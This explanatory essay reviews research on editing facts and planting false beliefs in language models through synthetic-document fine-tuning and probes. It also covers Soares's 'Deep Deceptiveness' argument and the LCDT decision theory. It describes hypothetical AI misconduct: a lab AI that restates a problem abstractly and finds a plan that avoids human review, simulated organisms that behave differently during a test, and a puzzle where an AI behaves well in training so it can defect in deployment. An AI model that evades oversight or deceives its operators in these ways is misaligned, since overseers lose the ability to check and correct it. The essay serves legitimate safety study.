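Knowledge editing methods change a single fact in a trained language model, usually by adjusting a small part of its parameters. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test of how such a change affects related facts. The models used in the paper are now very old, but the test separates several effects that a general score would combine.

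The test treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Prince", "sibling" and "Tyka Nelson". An edit replaces the object or adds another one. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The researchers then ask the AI about facts that should change and facts that should stay the same.

| What the model should do | Example |
|---|---|
| Draw logical consequences | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
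| Combine the edit with facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Combine the edit with facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Recognise other names for the subject | Prince Rogers Nelson has the new sibling |
| Keep other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still a sibling |
| Keep other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same |

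The researchers made 4,000 edits. Half added true recent facts, and the other half added false claims, such as that London is the capital of France. They counted only edits that worked and only questions whose original answers the model had known, so a low score cannot come from failed edits or facts the model never knew.

They compared three editing methods, MEND, ROME and MEMIT. ROME, for example, treats part of the network as a memory in which the model looks up facts by their subject. It changes the memory so that looking up "Prince" returns the new fact, but it does not update other facts that depend on this one.

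The edits almost always carried over to other names for the subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. They did much worse on the other checks, and average accuracy across all six was between 38% and 66%. On GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the methods scored as follows on four of the checks.

| Check | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
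| Facts about the new object | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Other facts about the subject | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

The last row shows severe collateral damage. After an edit to one fact about a subject, the model got more than 60% of the questions about other facts wrong. It had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit, and the correct answers had not changed.

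Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers that LLaMA, a model with seven billion parameters, gave after edits with ROME. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them, something like "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong name or unrelated text in the remaining 34.5%. It had mostly lost the ability to answer, and its mistakes did not look like a cascade of the new falsehoods needed to support the first one.

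Some results do support the idea that well-connected facts are harder to change. When the researchers used ROME on another model, GPT-J, the edited model drew 53.8% of the logical consequences correctly for randomly chosen subjects, but only 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more facts attached to them. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) also reports that, across earlier studies, edited models did worse as questions required more intermediate steps.

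But the models could work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues also left the parameters unchanged and started the question with "Imagine that", followed by the false fact. On LLaMA, this scored an average of 29 percentage points higher than ROME. GPT-3, a much larger model, scored between 78% and 90% with the same approach. So the poor results came largely from how the methods changed the parameters. RippleEdits also tested only facts closely related to each edited one, so it would not have detected, for example, that a change to the capital of France had altered the population of Poland.

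### Training on a whole false world

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested synthetic document fine-tuning, which makes a much broader change. The developer writes a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true. Another language model turns it into thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and the developer trains the target model on them. The researchers usually generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), at a cost of about $80 per fact. They mainly tested the method on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

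The description contains the supporting lies that Yudkowsky said a lie would need. One false fact was that traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Its description includes an invented discoverer, a study of 14 million trades, brain scans and a successful hedge fund. Another false fact was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. The writer has to decide whether this changes the length of the year or something keeps it the same. The method therefore plants a group of beliefs, which the people who prepare the documents have to make consistent.

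The researchers planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time. The facts fell into four groups. Five concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as that President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days. Five concerned earlier events, including a 2022 vote in which Kansas supposedly removed abortion rights from its constitution. Another five were plausible-sounding technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The last nine were egregious, meaning they contradicted basic knowledge. One was that arithmetic varies from place to place, so 2 + 2 does not always have the same answer.

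To test how widely the model applied a false belief, the researchers set tasks that depended on the false fact but did not mention it. One egregious false fact was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model had to write software for a smart oven, explain safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The last task is several steps away from the false fact. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so bakeries would spend more on maintaining them.

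Models trained on the documents used most of the false facts in such tasks, but used the egregious ones less reliably. In one test, the model trained on the Fibonacci effect had to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. It cited the invented brain scans and hedge fund to explain the demand, and estimated $66 million. A model edited with AlphaEdit, a newer relative of MEMIT, never mentioned the effect and estimated $23.4 million. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, so it had the same difficulty making an edited fact spread as the early methods in RippleEdits.

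Much of the difference came from the variety of the documents. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of the description. These models answered direct questions about the false fact almost as well, but used it much less in indirect tasks. How a model learns a false fact can therefore affect whether it stores the fact but rarely reasons from it, or connects the fact to much of its other knowledge.

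### Arguing with the model

The researchers then tried to talk the models out of their false beliefs by telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The model trained on the Kansas story still said the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. For comparison, the researchers put the same story in the instructions of a model that had not been trained on it. Under the same challenge, that model correctly said voters had rejected the amendment.

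The trained models also kept most of their false beliefs through four rounds of debate with another AI. When the researchers pointed out facts that contradicted a belief, the models often replied that the matter needed a "nuanced understanding" and suggested vaguely that both could be true. This resembles the start of Yudkowsky's cascade, because the model says something new to protect the old falsehood. But a vague excuse about one subject doesn't show that a rule of reasoning has changed. An experimenter would have to find the model making similar excuses about subjects that had nothing to do with its training.

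Longer reasoning did not help much either. The researchers let Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, think for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions. It changed its position during its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. This goes against the prediction that an AI will find the inconsistency by itself and correct it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not reward models for questioning their firmest beliefs, so a future model trained to do this might behave differently.

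Strong evidence had a larger effect. When the researchers made it look as if the model had searched the web and found a detailed account of the truth, belief in the false fact dropped substantially. A false account similarly weakened belief in the truth among models that had never been trained on the false fact. Both kinds of model tended to believe whatever authoritative text they had just read, so the trained models were not protecting their beliefs from evidence.

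A planted false belief is hard to maintain in an AI that can look things up. The developer has to keep the AI away from good sources or find the kind of protection that the reader of "AGI Ruin" described. If a language model's parameters stay fixed, a search result can correct the belief only while that result remains in the conversation. An AI that kept learning from what it read might lose the belief permanently.

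### Beliefs that contradict too much

The egregious facts were the hardest to plant. The probability the model gave each false answer before training explained about 60% of the variation in success on most tests. Egregious facts also needed more varied training. One was that programmers commonly write comments telling reviewers to ignore the code below. When the researchers repeated 2,000 documents many times instead of using 40,000 different ones, with the same total amount of training, belief in this fact fell from 80% to 50%. Belief in the more plausible facts did not fall.

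The false law of gravity shows how much an egregious fact can contradict. For a planet in a circular orbit, the true law makes the length of the year proportional to r^1.5, where r is the distance from the Sun. An inverse cube law would make it proportional to r². Mars is about 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would be about 2.3 Earth years under the false law, while the true law gives the 1.9 that astronomers observe. The model's training data includes many such observations, and a description of the false world can explain away only some of them.

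The model trained on this law did not hold it consistently. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong. The reader of "AGI Ruin" had predicted roughly the opposite, that an AI would repeat the falsehood to its operators and use the truth in its own calculations.

Another experiment produced something closer to the predicted split. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false fact was true. When they removed the instruction, the model gave the true answer again. It had learned to give false answers as part of a role, and its ordinary beliefs had not changed. Warning the model did not have this effect. When each document began with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make the model believe something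 false, the model still came to believe the more plausible false claims, and only its belief in the egregious ones fell.

A developer who relies on a planted belief therefore needs to know whether the model believes it or is playing a role. Slocum and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input. They trained the probes to tell true statements from false ones on unrelated subjects, then applied them to the planted facts. The probes mostly classified the planted falsehoods as true and the original facts as false, except with the most egregious falsehoods.

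In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to detect the false ones. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all five about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. One internal feature that the probes relied on also responds to hypothetical questions, so the model may treat some planted facts partly as "what if" stories. But the probes may also have picked up on the style of the documents, which used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, so detecting a planted fact does not prove that the model disbelieves it.

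*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers who plant a fact in a model still face the problem of finding out what it believes. They have to check a planted belief much as they would any other, and the model may be playing a role or may answer differently in another context. For example, the inverse cube model's apparent belief depended on the kind of question it was asked.

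### Effects on other knowledge

The training could also make a model bring up its false fact where it did not belong. One model had learned that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results. In one example, it brought up Relyvrio when a user asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a tag that the model did not have to learn to predict. The model then learned to associate the subject with the tag. It still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before training.

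*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* looks for a more general kind of damage, a weaker ability to tell true from false. Its author planted three of the egregious facts in two smaller Llama models, then used a probe to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each model treated other statements as true. These statements were obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China or that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. For comparison, the author also trained the larger of the two models, which has eight billion parameters, on three sets of ordinary text.

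| Training text | Average score for true statements | Average score for false statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| False baking advice | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| A false report of a new dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Arithmetic that varies from place to place | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Conversations about booking flights | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Conversations with a helpful assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Correct mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 |

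The false arithmetic had the largest effect, as the cascade argument predicts. But the larger model's scores for other falsehoods stayed close to zero, so it did not start to treat them as true. Its scores for true statements went down instead. The author concludes that false facts in particular weaken the distinction between true and false.

The comparison with correct mathematics makes this doubtful, because training on correct mathematics reduced the gap between true and false statements by 0.13, almost as much as the average of 0.15 for the three false facts. Training on any narrow and unusual set of texts might have a similar effect. A fairer comparison would be to train the model on synthetic documents about a true fact. The study also did not test the models on sums, so it cannot show whether believing in variable arithmetic made them worse at ordinary arithmetic.

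The same study measured how far each falsehood spread to related beliefs. In the larger model, the score for variable arithmetic rose from 0.40 to 0.94. Scores for statements that this falsehood makes more likely rose by 0.16 on average, and scores for their opposites fell by 0.26. The score for the false baking advice rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but scores for related statements hardly changed. This fits the idea that a falsehood about arithmetic is connected to more beliefs than one about cakes, although one example of each is very little evidence. In the smaller model, which has three billion parameters, the baking advice spread much further, but training also changed the scores for unrelated statements.

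The effects of other kinds of training also seem to weaken on topics further in meaning from the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political views shifted less on questions further from those conversations, but the training still affected how they behaved on a test of gender bias.

A newer method might avoid retraining a model for every false fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains a model once, on synthetic documents about many facts, each with its fact stated at the top. The aim is for the model to treat any false fact that later appears in its prompt as if it had learned it in its original training. This works nearly as well as training on one fact at a time on some tests and falls short on others, but belief was still rising as the researchers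 added more facts to the training. A developer could then remove a false belief by deleting it from the prompt, provided the model had not used it in anything it wrote and would read again.

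## An AI trained not to think about deceiving its operators

An AI can be honest without being kept ignorant or given false beliefs, as long as it never plans to mislead its operators. One simple proposal is to penalise deceptive thoughts in training until the AI stops having them. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that this may seem to work while an AI is immature and then fail as it becomes more capable. He wrote the essay after talking to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think the proposal had a decent chance of working.

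Soares mentions two well-known obstacles. Developers may be unable to read an AI's thoughts, in which case they can only penalise deceptive outputs. Or they may be able to read its thoughts at first, but their training then teaches it to think in ways they cannot read. He thinks a deeper problem would remain even if developers overcame both obstacles.

### The argument in steps

The essay makes its case mostly through a story, and one later reviewer wished for a version that relied less on stories. The argument runs roughly as follows:

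1. Unless developers do extremely well at choosing an AI's goals, deceiving them will sometimes help it reach those goals. This is a fact about the AI's situation, like the fact that a building's back door is unlocked.
2. A capable AI has general inference patterns for finding and using helpful facts, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle.
3. None of these patterns is deceptive by itself, and the AI needs them for ordinary work.
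4. The patterns can combine in ways that never came up in training. Some combinations produce a plan that misleads the operators without including any thought that the block recognises.
5. To prevent every such combination, developers would have to restrict the general patterns themselves.

Soares writes, "Deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts." A block on deceptive thoughts therefore either misses some of the reasoning that leads to deception or damages the AI's reasoning about everything else.

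Covering every route would be hard. In a made-up example, an AI with 100 inference patterns can string five of them together in 10 billion ways. If only one chain in a billion ended in a deceptive plan, there would still be ten such chains, and training could not try all 10 billion to find them. Yudkowsky's mathematician had similar trouble with 333, because ordinary arithmetic kept leading to new ways of discovering that it is not prime.

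### The laboratory story

In the story, an AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. The operators read long or unusual instructions before the work starts, and sometimes reject them. The developers left the rejected cases out of the AI's training so that it would not learn to treat human interruption as a failure. It therefore remembers only instructions that went through after a delay. It works out that delays grow faster than the length of the instructions, and estimates a more than 1% chance that its next batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

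Human review causes the delays, but the AI cannot think of this because its training cuts off thoughts about review, treating them as a first step towards deception. It can still investigate an unexplained delay as it would any other obstacle, but its thoughts stop each time it gets close to the explanation. A monitoring process inside the AI detects that useful work keeps stopping and treats this as a fault.

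When restarting the work does not help, the monitoring process restates the problem as an abstract network of points and links, a form the AI normally uses for things like strategy games. The block has never operated on problems in this form. The AI searches the network and finds a plan that in effect avoids the review. The network stands in for the forbidden thought, much as the unnamed variable stood in for the flood in the basement.

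Afterwards the AI translates its solution back into ordinary terms to see what had gone wrong. It finds that it already had the knowledge it needed, so it examines its own thinking. It discovers that thoughts on certain topics fail and starts to repair them. This is one way an AI might detect a block.

Soares calls the story fanciful and unlikely. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, asked why the AI would turn to an abstract network when something more mundane might work, and Soares agreed the question was fair. The story also depends on an oddly inconsistent block, which stops one process from thinking about operator review but lets another describe, for use in the network, how carefully each operator checks the AI's work. A block strict enough to stop the first process might well stop the second.

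Soares answers such doubts by arguing that an AI's thoughts must be organised in some way, and that any other set of inference patterns would have some other weakness. That is plausible, but one invented example is not enough to show that it is true of every possible design.

*Thoughts on solving deep deception*, a follow-up from later in 2023, retells a real case of deception without deceptive thoughts. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and mutated. To limit how fast they copied, he tested each mutated organism in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Eventually some organisms evolved to stop copying during the test and resume afterwards. They had no thoughts to inspect, and the behaviour spread because organisms that were slow in the test and fast outside it left more copies.

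The case supports the claim that a process can produce deception that any search for deceptive thinking would miss. But Ofria's organisms had many generations to evolve around his test, while an AI would have to do something similar by trying out different ways of thinking while in use. The follow-up argues that a long deployment would give it enough time.

### Why one block is cheap and the other crippling

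Tasks such as designing an enzyme rarely require a plan to mislead anyone, so an AI trained to drop every openly deceptive thought can do almost as well on its training tasks as before. But it would do worse at nearly everything if it could no longer look at problems from another angle.

Developers might try something in between and extend the block to abstract networks. But a plan for getting past an opponent in a strategy game may look much like a plan for getting past a reviewer when both are represented as points and links. Blocking one might impair the other, much as removing 28 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B damaged its performance on both sums and dates. Soares gives no figures for any of these drawbacks, although researchers have since measured how safety training affects some models' reasoning.

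He also describes an extreme case in which the AI decides it is not clever enough for a task and builds another AI to do it. If it doesn't copy its own block into the new system, that system may deceive people. Leaving out the block is not itself deceptive, so nothing in the first AI would stop it from doing so.

On this view, early success should not reassure developers much. An immature AI may only be able to find the direct routes to deception, which are the ones that training covers. Suppose someone gives Soares's argument a 50% chance of being right, and expects an immature AI to pass its honesty tests with a probability of 0.9 if he is right and 0.99 if he is wrong. If the AI passes, they should lower their estimate only to about 48%. Similarly, Soares says, a person's unwillingness to stab a hundred civilians is weak evidence about whether they would drop a nuclear bomb that kills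 tens of thousands.

Deception might appear too suddenly for developers to catch it. Training changes an AI in small steps, but those steps may improve its general problem-solving on many harmless tasks. The AI could already be a strong problem-solver when it first uses that ability to deceive. This possibility also makes the argument hard to refute, because its supporters can discount good results from any AI they consider immature.

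### Two ways out

Soares does not think the problem is impossible. One solution is to build an AI that would not in fact advance its goals by deceiving its operators. Such an AI could reason without restriction about whether to deceive them and would conclude that it should not. This would not block any line of reasoning, so the AI's world-model would stay intact.

*Thoughts on solving deep deception* recommends a version of this in which not deceiving people is one of the AI's own goals. The AI in the laboratory could have understood that its plan would mislead the operators, but it never considered the question. That goal would have given it a reason to consider it. The essay's hope is that developers will learn to find an AI's goals in its internals and steer them, though this will probably be difficult. Ofria solved his own problem by constantly watching the organisms and deleting any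 that sped up. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't be enough for a powerful AI, because people might notice the harm too late to stop it.

The other solution is to ensure that the AI never combines its inference patterns in a way that reveals the benefits of deception. Soares believes that most optimists have this in mind, and that penalties in training will not achieve it. To do that, he writes, "you've got to understand that mind pretty dang well". Developers would probably have to approve the subjects the AI may think about. The AI would have to alert them whenever a clever new combination sharply raised its predicted chance of success, and many skilled people would have to review the alerts. The AI could keep its general patterns, but it would presumably work much more slowly.

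Xu thought most people who want a non-deceptive AI would rather train it to report its own thoughts faithfully. Soares replied that this has a similar problem, because an AI may understand its own thinking but not care about reporting it, and shallow training in honest reporting may fail as the AI becomes more capable.

### Can an aversion to deception grow with the AI?

Readers of the essay disagreed about whether training can produce anything better than crude reflexes. One commenter thought the story's outcome was inevitable because the AI applies all its intelligence to biology and none to being honest. If it also had a strong desire to be honest, and still wanted to have that desire after thinking it over, it would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead people, and a more intelligent AI would be better at finding them.

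The commenter used a hot stove to explain how such a desire could form. Someone who touches a hot stove comes to dislike the thought of touching it. Wanting to touch it makes touching it more likely, so the person also comes to dislike the thought of wanting to. An AI penalised for deception might likewise come to dislike wanting to deceive. The commenter was not sure that it would, because people can feel differently about the same desire. Most people find ice cream rewarding, but some are happy to love it and others see the craving as something to fight. Developers can also penalise only the deception they catch, so the AI might learn to avoid getting caught instead.

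The evidence from humans is mixed. Many people learn an aversion to lying that lasts even when a lie would benefit them. But one commenter objected that people lie constantly, to spare feelings or for small gains, and that they do limited damage mainly because few of them have much power. Another cited the economist Robin Hanson's view that people evolved to be bad at lying, and that their brains get around this by hiding their real motives from them. If Hanson is right, evolution gave people an aversion to deception but also a way to deceive others without realizing it.

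A critic of the stove example pointed out that touching a stove is a single act, whereas deception takes many forms. Developers would probably reward progress in biology and penalise thoughts that match certain patterns. The AI would then have one clear goal and a scattered set of reflexes, which it would treat as obstacles once it reflected on them. The defender of the stove example saw no reason why the biology goal had to prevail. Honesty and progress in biology each make the other harder, and the result could depend on which desire is stronger or came first.

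An agent can also have two competing desires and remain stable. The defender's example was an agent that tries to maximise log A + log B, where A could be its success at biology and B its honesty. If the agent divides one unit of effort between them, an even split gives −1.39, while 0.9 for biology and 0.1 for honesty gives −2.41. As honesty approaches zero, the value falls without limit, so the agent would not want to rewrite itself to stop caring about honesty. But it would still halve its honesty to more than double its success at biology, which is not what developers want.

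The same commenter conceded that penalties may be worse than rewards at producing a lasting desire. If an AI finds deception unpleasant to think about, it may also avoid checking whether its plans are deceptive. People often avoid looking for flaws in their own plans for a similar reason, although some learn to look anyway. Rewarding honesty might therefore work better than punishing deception.

### Is honesty harder to learn than other things?

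Some defenders of the essay argued that it is unusually hard to train an AI to avoid deception. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways to divide 300 situations into deceptive and honest ones, and no realistic amount of training data could rule out every wrong division. The AI will learn whichever remaining division comes most naturally to it, which may not be the one its developers intended.

Another reader replied that the same calculation applies to every concept, yet language models learned to write poetry, which nobody can define precisely. The defenders answered that models learned poetry as a by-product of predicting text, and that a mistake about what counts as a poem is harmless, while a capable AI with a slightly wrong idea of deception could do great damage. This difference in harm is a good reason to demand more precision about deception, but it does not show that the concept is harder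 to learn.

The reader also asked what would happen if the AI had ten times as much honesty training before it learned to restate problems abstractly. It might then begin its reasoning with how it would explain its plan to the operators. A defender replied that more examples of the same kind would not help, just as nobody learns a foreign language by hearing one sentence ten times as often. But developers could vary the examples. Slocum and colleagues found that models used planted facts much more widely when trained on varied documents than on paraphrases, so varied honesty training might carry over better to new situations.

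One reader proposed that the AI check its plans instead of its thoughts, and count any plan for getting around the check as deceptive too. The reader imagined a business whose staff refuse to break certain rules. Someone proposes handing a problem to an abstract search and hiring contractors to carry out whatever it recommends. A colleague objects that this is just a way around the rules, unless they can verify that the resulting plan follows the rules. An AI that reasoned like the colleague would check the search's plan before using it, however many chains of thought could lead to a deceptive plan. Another commenter suggested that the AI could treat misleading people as a bad consequence and avoid it through ordinary planning.

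The main objection was that any fixed check will eventually miss something. A reliable check would have to use the AI's full intelligence and improve along with it. An AI with such a check would in effect have honesty as a goal, and developers have no reliable way to give an AI a goal. The reader who proposed the check agreed with much of this, but hoped that honesty was simple enough for an AI to learn through careful early training.

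Early in training, an AI cannot yet endorse honesty on reflection, because that requires understanding itself and its operators' intentions. Those abilities also make an AI more dangerous. An AI without them is easier to contain, and crude aversions to deception might keep it honest until it can form better ones.

### What would test the argument

A general inference pattern is, almost by definition, not deceptive in itself. Experiments could test the argument's other claims, which are about AI systems.

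Whether deception helps an AI depends on its goals and on how people oversee it. Researchers could vary how much a model gains from a misleading answer and see whether it misleads them more often as the gain increases. A model could do so without plotting against its developers. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* (2024) distinguishes deception in general from deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The essay cites estimates of the chance of deceptive alignment from below 1% to about 25%, and one researcher who considers it likely. It takes no position on that chance, but argues that future AIs will very likely deceive people sometimes unless developers have a specific plan to prevent it.

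Researchers could test whether training against deception still works when a problem is restated. They could train a model not to deceive on one set of tasks, give it tasks with the same structure in an unfamiliar, abstract form, and repeat this with increasingly capable models. If Soares is right, the more capable models should stay honest on the familiar tasks but deceive more often on the abstract ones. If an aversion to deception can develop as an AI becomes more capable, they should become more honest on both.

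Researchers could also measure how much ability a model loses under a complete block. They could continue the training until the aversion covered the abstract tasks, then test the model on strategy games, route planning and unfamiliar problems. If it lost little ability, that would be evidence against the claim that such a block must be crippling. Suppressing an internal feature linked to deception would be another kind of block, and it might do different damage.

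These experiments all need a way to decide when a model has deceived someone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that separating strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which are hard to establish and may not always be clearly true or false. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internals that it believes one thing and says another. But the AI in the laboratory story might show no such conflict, because it never thinks about deceiving anyone.

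Researchers could instead record how often operators end up with a false belief that helps the model complete its task. Some of these cases would be ordinary misunderstandings. To estimate how many, researchers could run matching tasks in which the same false belief gives the model no advantage, and see whether operators form it less often.

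## An AI that ignores its own influence on others

The AI in Soares's laboratory story never worked out that people were reviewing its instructions, because its training cut off thoughts about review. A developer could instead let an AI understand its reviewers fully and change only how it compares its own options. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger (2021) propose a rule under which an agent chooses as if its actions could not affect any other agent. "Agent" here means anything that makes decisions, including people, other AIs and the same AI at a later time.

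The rule is deliberately too broad because nobody has an exact definition of deception. Deceiving someone on purpose means choosing an action for its effect on that person, so an AI that disregards all such effects should have no reason to deceive anyone, however deception is defined.

### Causal decision theory and influence diagrams

Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) is a modified form of causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action whose effects have the highest expected value.

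An influence diagram shows such a choice as a network. Squares stand for decisions, circles for events and diamonds for things the agent values. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and each node has a rule for calculating its value from the nodes that point to it. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, compares this to a spreadsheet and gives the example of a game where a player adds the numbers on a green die and a red die. Anyone can edit the diagram to describe a game that does not exist, such as one where the red die has a six on every face. The chance of scoring 12 then rises from 1 in 36 to 1 in 6, and the rest of the diagram works as before.

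### How the rule works

LCDT edits the diagram in a similar way each time the AI makes a choice:

1. Mark every node that stands for a decision by another agent or by the AI itself in the future.
2. Follow each path from the AI's present decision to a marked node, and cut the last arrow on that path.
3. Give the marked node fixed probabilities, by averaging over what the AI expected itself to do before it started choosing. This expectation is its prior.
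4. Work out the expected value of each action in the edited diagram and choose the best.

Suppose an AI writes a report on a project, and a manager reads it and decides whether to approve the next stage. Approval is worth 10 points to the AI. The manager approves with probability 0.5 after an honest report and 0.9 after a misleading one. Making a misleading report convincing takes extra work, for which the AI loses 1 point.

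Under CDT, the honest report has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the misleading one 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so the AI misleads the manager. Under LCDT, the AI removes the causal link from its report to the manager's decision and treats the chance of approval as fixed. If it previously expected to be honest with probability 0.8, that chance is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

| Rule | Chance of approval, honest report | Chance of approval, misleading report | Value of honest report | Value of misleading report |
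|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 | 8 |
| LCDT | 0.58 | 0.58 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

A different prior would change both LCDT values by the same amount, so the AI would still choose the honest report. LCDT removes a reason to mislead people but doesn't add a reason to be honest, so the AI chooses that report only because it takes less work. If checking the facts took longer than inventing them, the AI would invent them.

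Shimi and Hubinger accept this because their aim is an AI that never hides its faults. They illustrate the aim with a puzzle. Its smallest version has one training step, watched by an overseer, and one unwatched deployment step. The AI cannot tell which step it is at. Defecting earns it 1 in training and 4 in deployment, and ends the game either way. Cooperating earns nothing, but in training it moves the AI on to deployment.

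An AI that always defects earns 1. If it cooperates with probability 3/8 at each step, it earns 1.56 on average, so it gains by behaving well often enough to reach deployment. An LCDT agent disregards its effect on the overseer, so it has no reason to prefer either action in training. It still gains by defecting in deployment, so it always defects. The developers see the bad behaviour in training, when they can still correct it.

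### What the AI loses

An LCDT agent cannot ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that asking makes no difference. It also has no reason to give a person the right answer if its only reward is that person's approval. In a comment on the essay, Holtman pointed out that the agent would not respond to rewards given by a human, since every action would seem to earn the same reward. It might do very well if a sensor measured its success instead.

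The agent also treats its own later decisions as another agent's, which makes it worse at planning. It could still begin a long project, such as building a factory, if its prior implied that its later self would probably continue the work. One commenter suggested a prior under which the agent expects never to act again, which would prevent long-term plans. But this would also stop the agent from gathering information now to think about later, which difficult problems usually require. Shimi and Hubinger leave open where the prior should come from.

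They expect the rule to be most useful for imitation. For instance, the AI could be rewarded only for correctly predicting the answer a person would reach with help from copies of themselves, each of whom could consult further copies. Since the AI's output has no effect on these imagined people, LCDT has no arrows to cut, and the AI can use everything it knows about them.

However, this may not work for a detailed simulation of people, because a good one might contain parts that count as agents. The AI would then misjudge what happens when it adjusts those parts. Hubinger called this a real concern. The AI might be able to imitate people without running anything like an agent inside itself, but it is unclear whether it could do so efficiently.

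### The burnt kite

A commenter on the essay doubted that an AI could make such a false assumption without contradicting itself. For example, the AI might be deciding whether to burn someone's kite, while the owner can move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily. If the AI put the chance of burning the kite at 10% beforehand, it must still assume after the fire that the owner is 90% likely to have all three options. It might then be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the owner is still flying it.

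The commenter argued that almost any action with an effect on the world changes what somebody can do later. To avoid contradictions, the AI would have to assume that its actions do nothing. The only coherent version of LCDT would then give the AI no preference between any two actions.

Hubinger was willing to accept the contradiction. The AI learns with an accurate model and cuts the arrows only when it makes a decision, so the false assumption does not affect what it learns. Yudkowsky's false sum, 222 + 222 = 555, was dangerous because the AI would keep finding evidence against it. An LCDT agent can watch how people react to what it does, record their reactions correctly and predict them better next time.

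The contradiction can still lead to bad choices. Holtman noted that an edited diagram always gives a value for each action, but it may describe a very strange world, such as one where the owner mimes flying an invisible kite. The diagram's rules come from ordinary situations, so they may give poor answers in impossible ones.

The answer can even depend on how someone drew the diagram. Suppose burning the kite for warmth is worth 1 to the AI, and the owner's fun in flying it is worth 10. Under the prior, the owner has an 80% chance of choosing to fly it. The fun depends only on the owner's choice in one diagram, but in another it also depends directly on whether the kite exists.

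| Diagram | Value of leaving the kite alone under LCDT | Value of burning it under LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Fun depends only on the owner's choice | 8 | 9 |
| Fun also depends on the kite | 8 | 1 |

The two diagrams agree before LCDT's cut, because nobody chooses to fly a burnt kite. After the cut, the AI burns the kite under the first diagram and leaves it alone under the second. The behaviour under the first diagram is a more serious problem than the contradiction, because the AI would accept any amount of harm to the owner's fun for a tiny gain elsewhere.

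Hubinger again answers that the AI would do this openly in training, where developers could correct it. The commenter agreed that the AI would not be deceptive but doubted that developers could find one that consistently behaved well. Developers would have to find and fix a great many harmful side effects, all of which the AI would ignore under the rule.

### A belief or an objective?

Another commenter thought that an AI clever enough to build a causal model would also notice the missing arrows. Hubinger replied that it should know the effects those arrows represent exist, but not care about them. It also wouldn't rewrite itself to use another rule, because under LCDT it assumes that changing its future decisions achieves nothing.

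On this reading, the assumption defines the AI's objective, not a belief about the world. The AI wants good outcomes but gives no weight to any it brings about through another agent's decisions. It is like the juror who disregards testimony without disbelieving it. Learning more about those outcomes would not show that the AI was mistaken.

This answers the worry that a smarter AI would realize the assumption is false. It does not make the objective good, because an AI that gives no weight to its effects on people's decisions can still harm people, for example by burning their kites. An objective also needs a clear boundary, and LCDT's boundary has two gaps.

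One problem is that an AI can change what a person's decision does without influencing the decision itself. If someone is about to press button A or button B, the AI can swap the wires behind them. The path from the wires to the outcome does not pass through the person's choice, so LCDT leaves that path intact. Shimi replied that the AI would have no reason to hide the swap. The commenter who raised the problem agreed that the AI would not try to hide it, but warned that developers would correct the swaps they noticed and leave the ones they missed.

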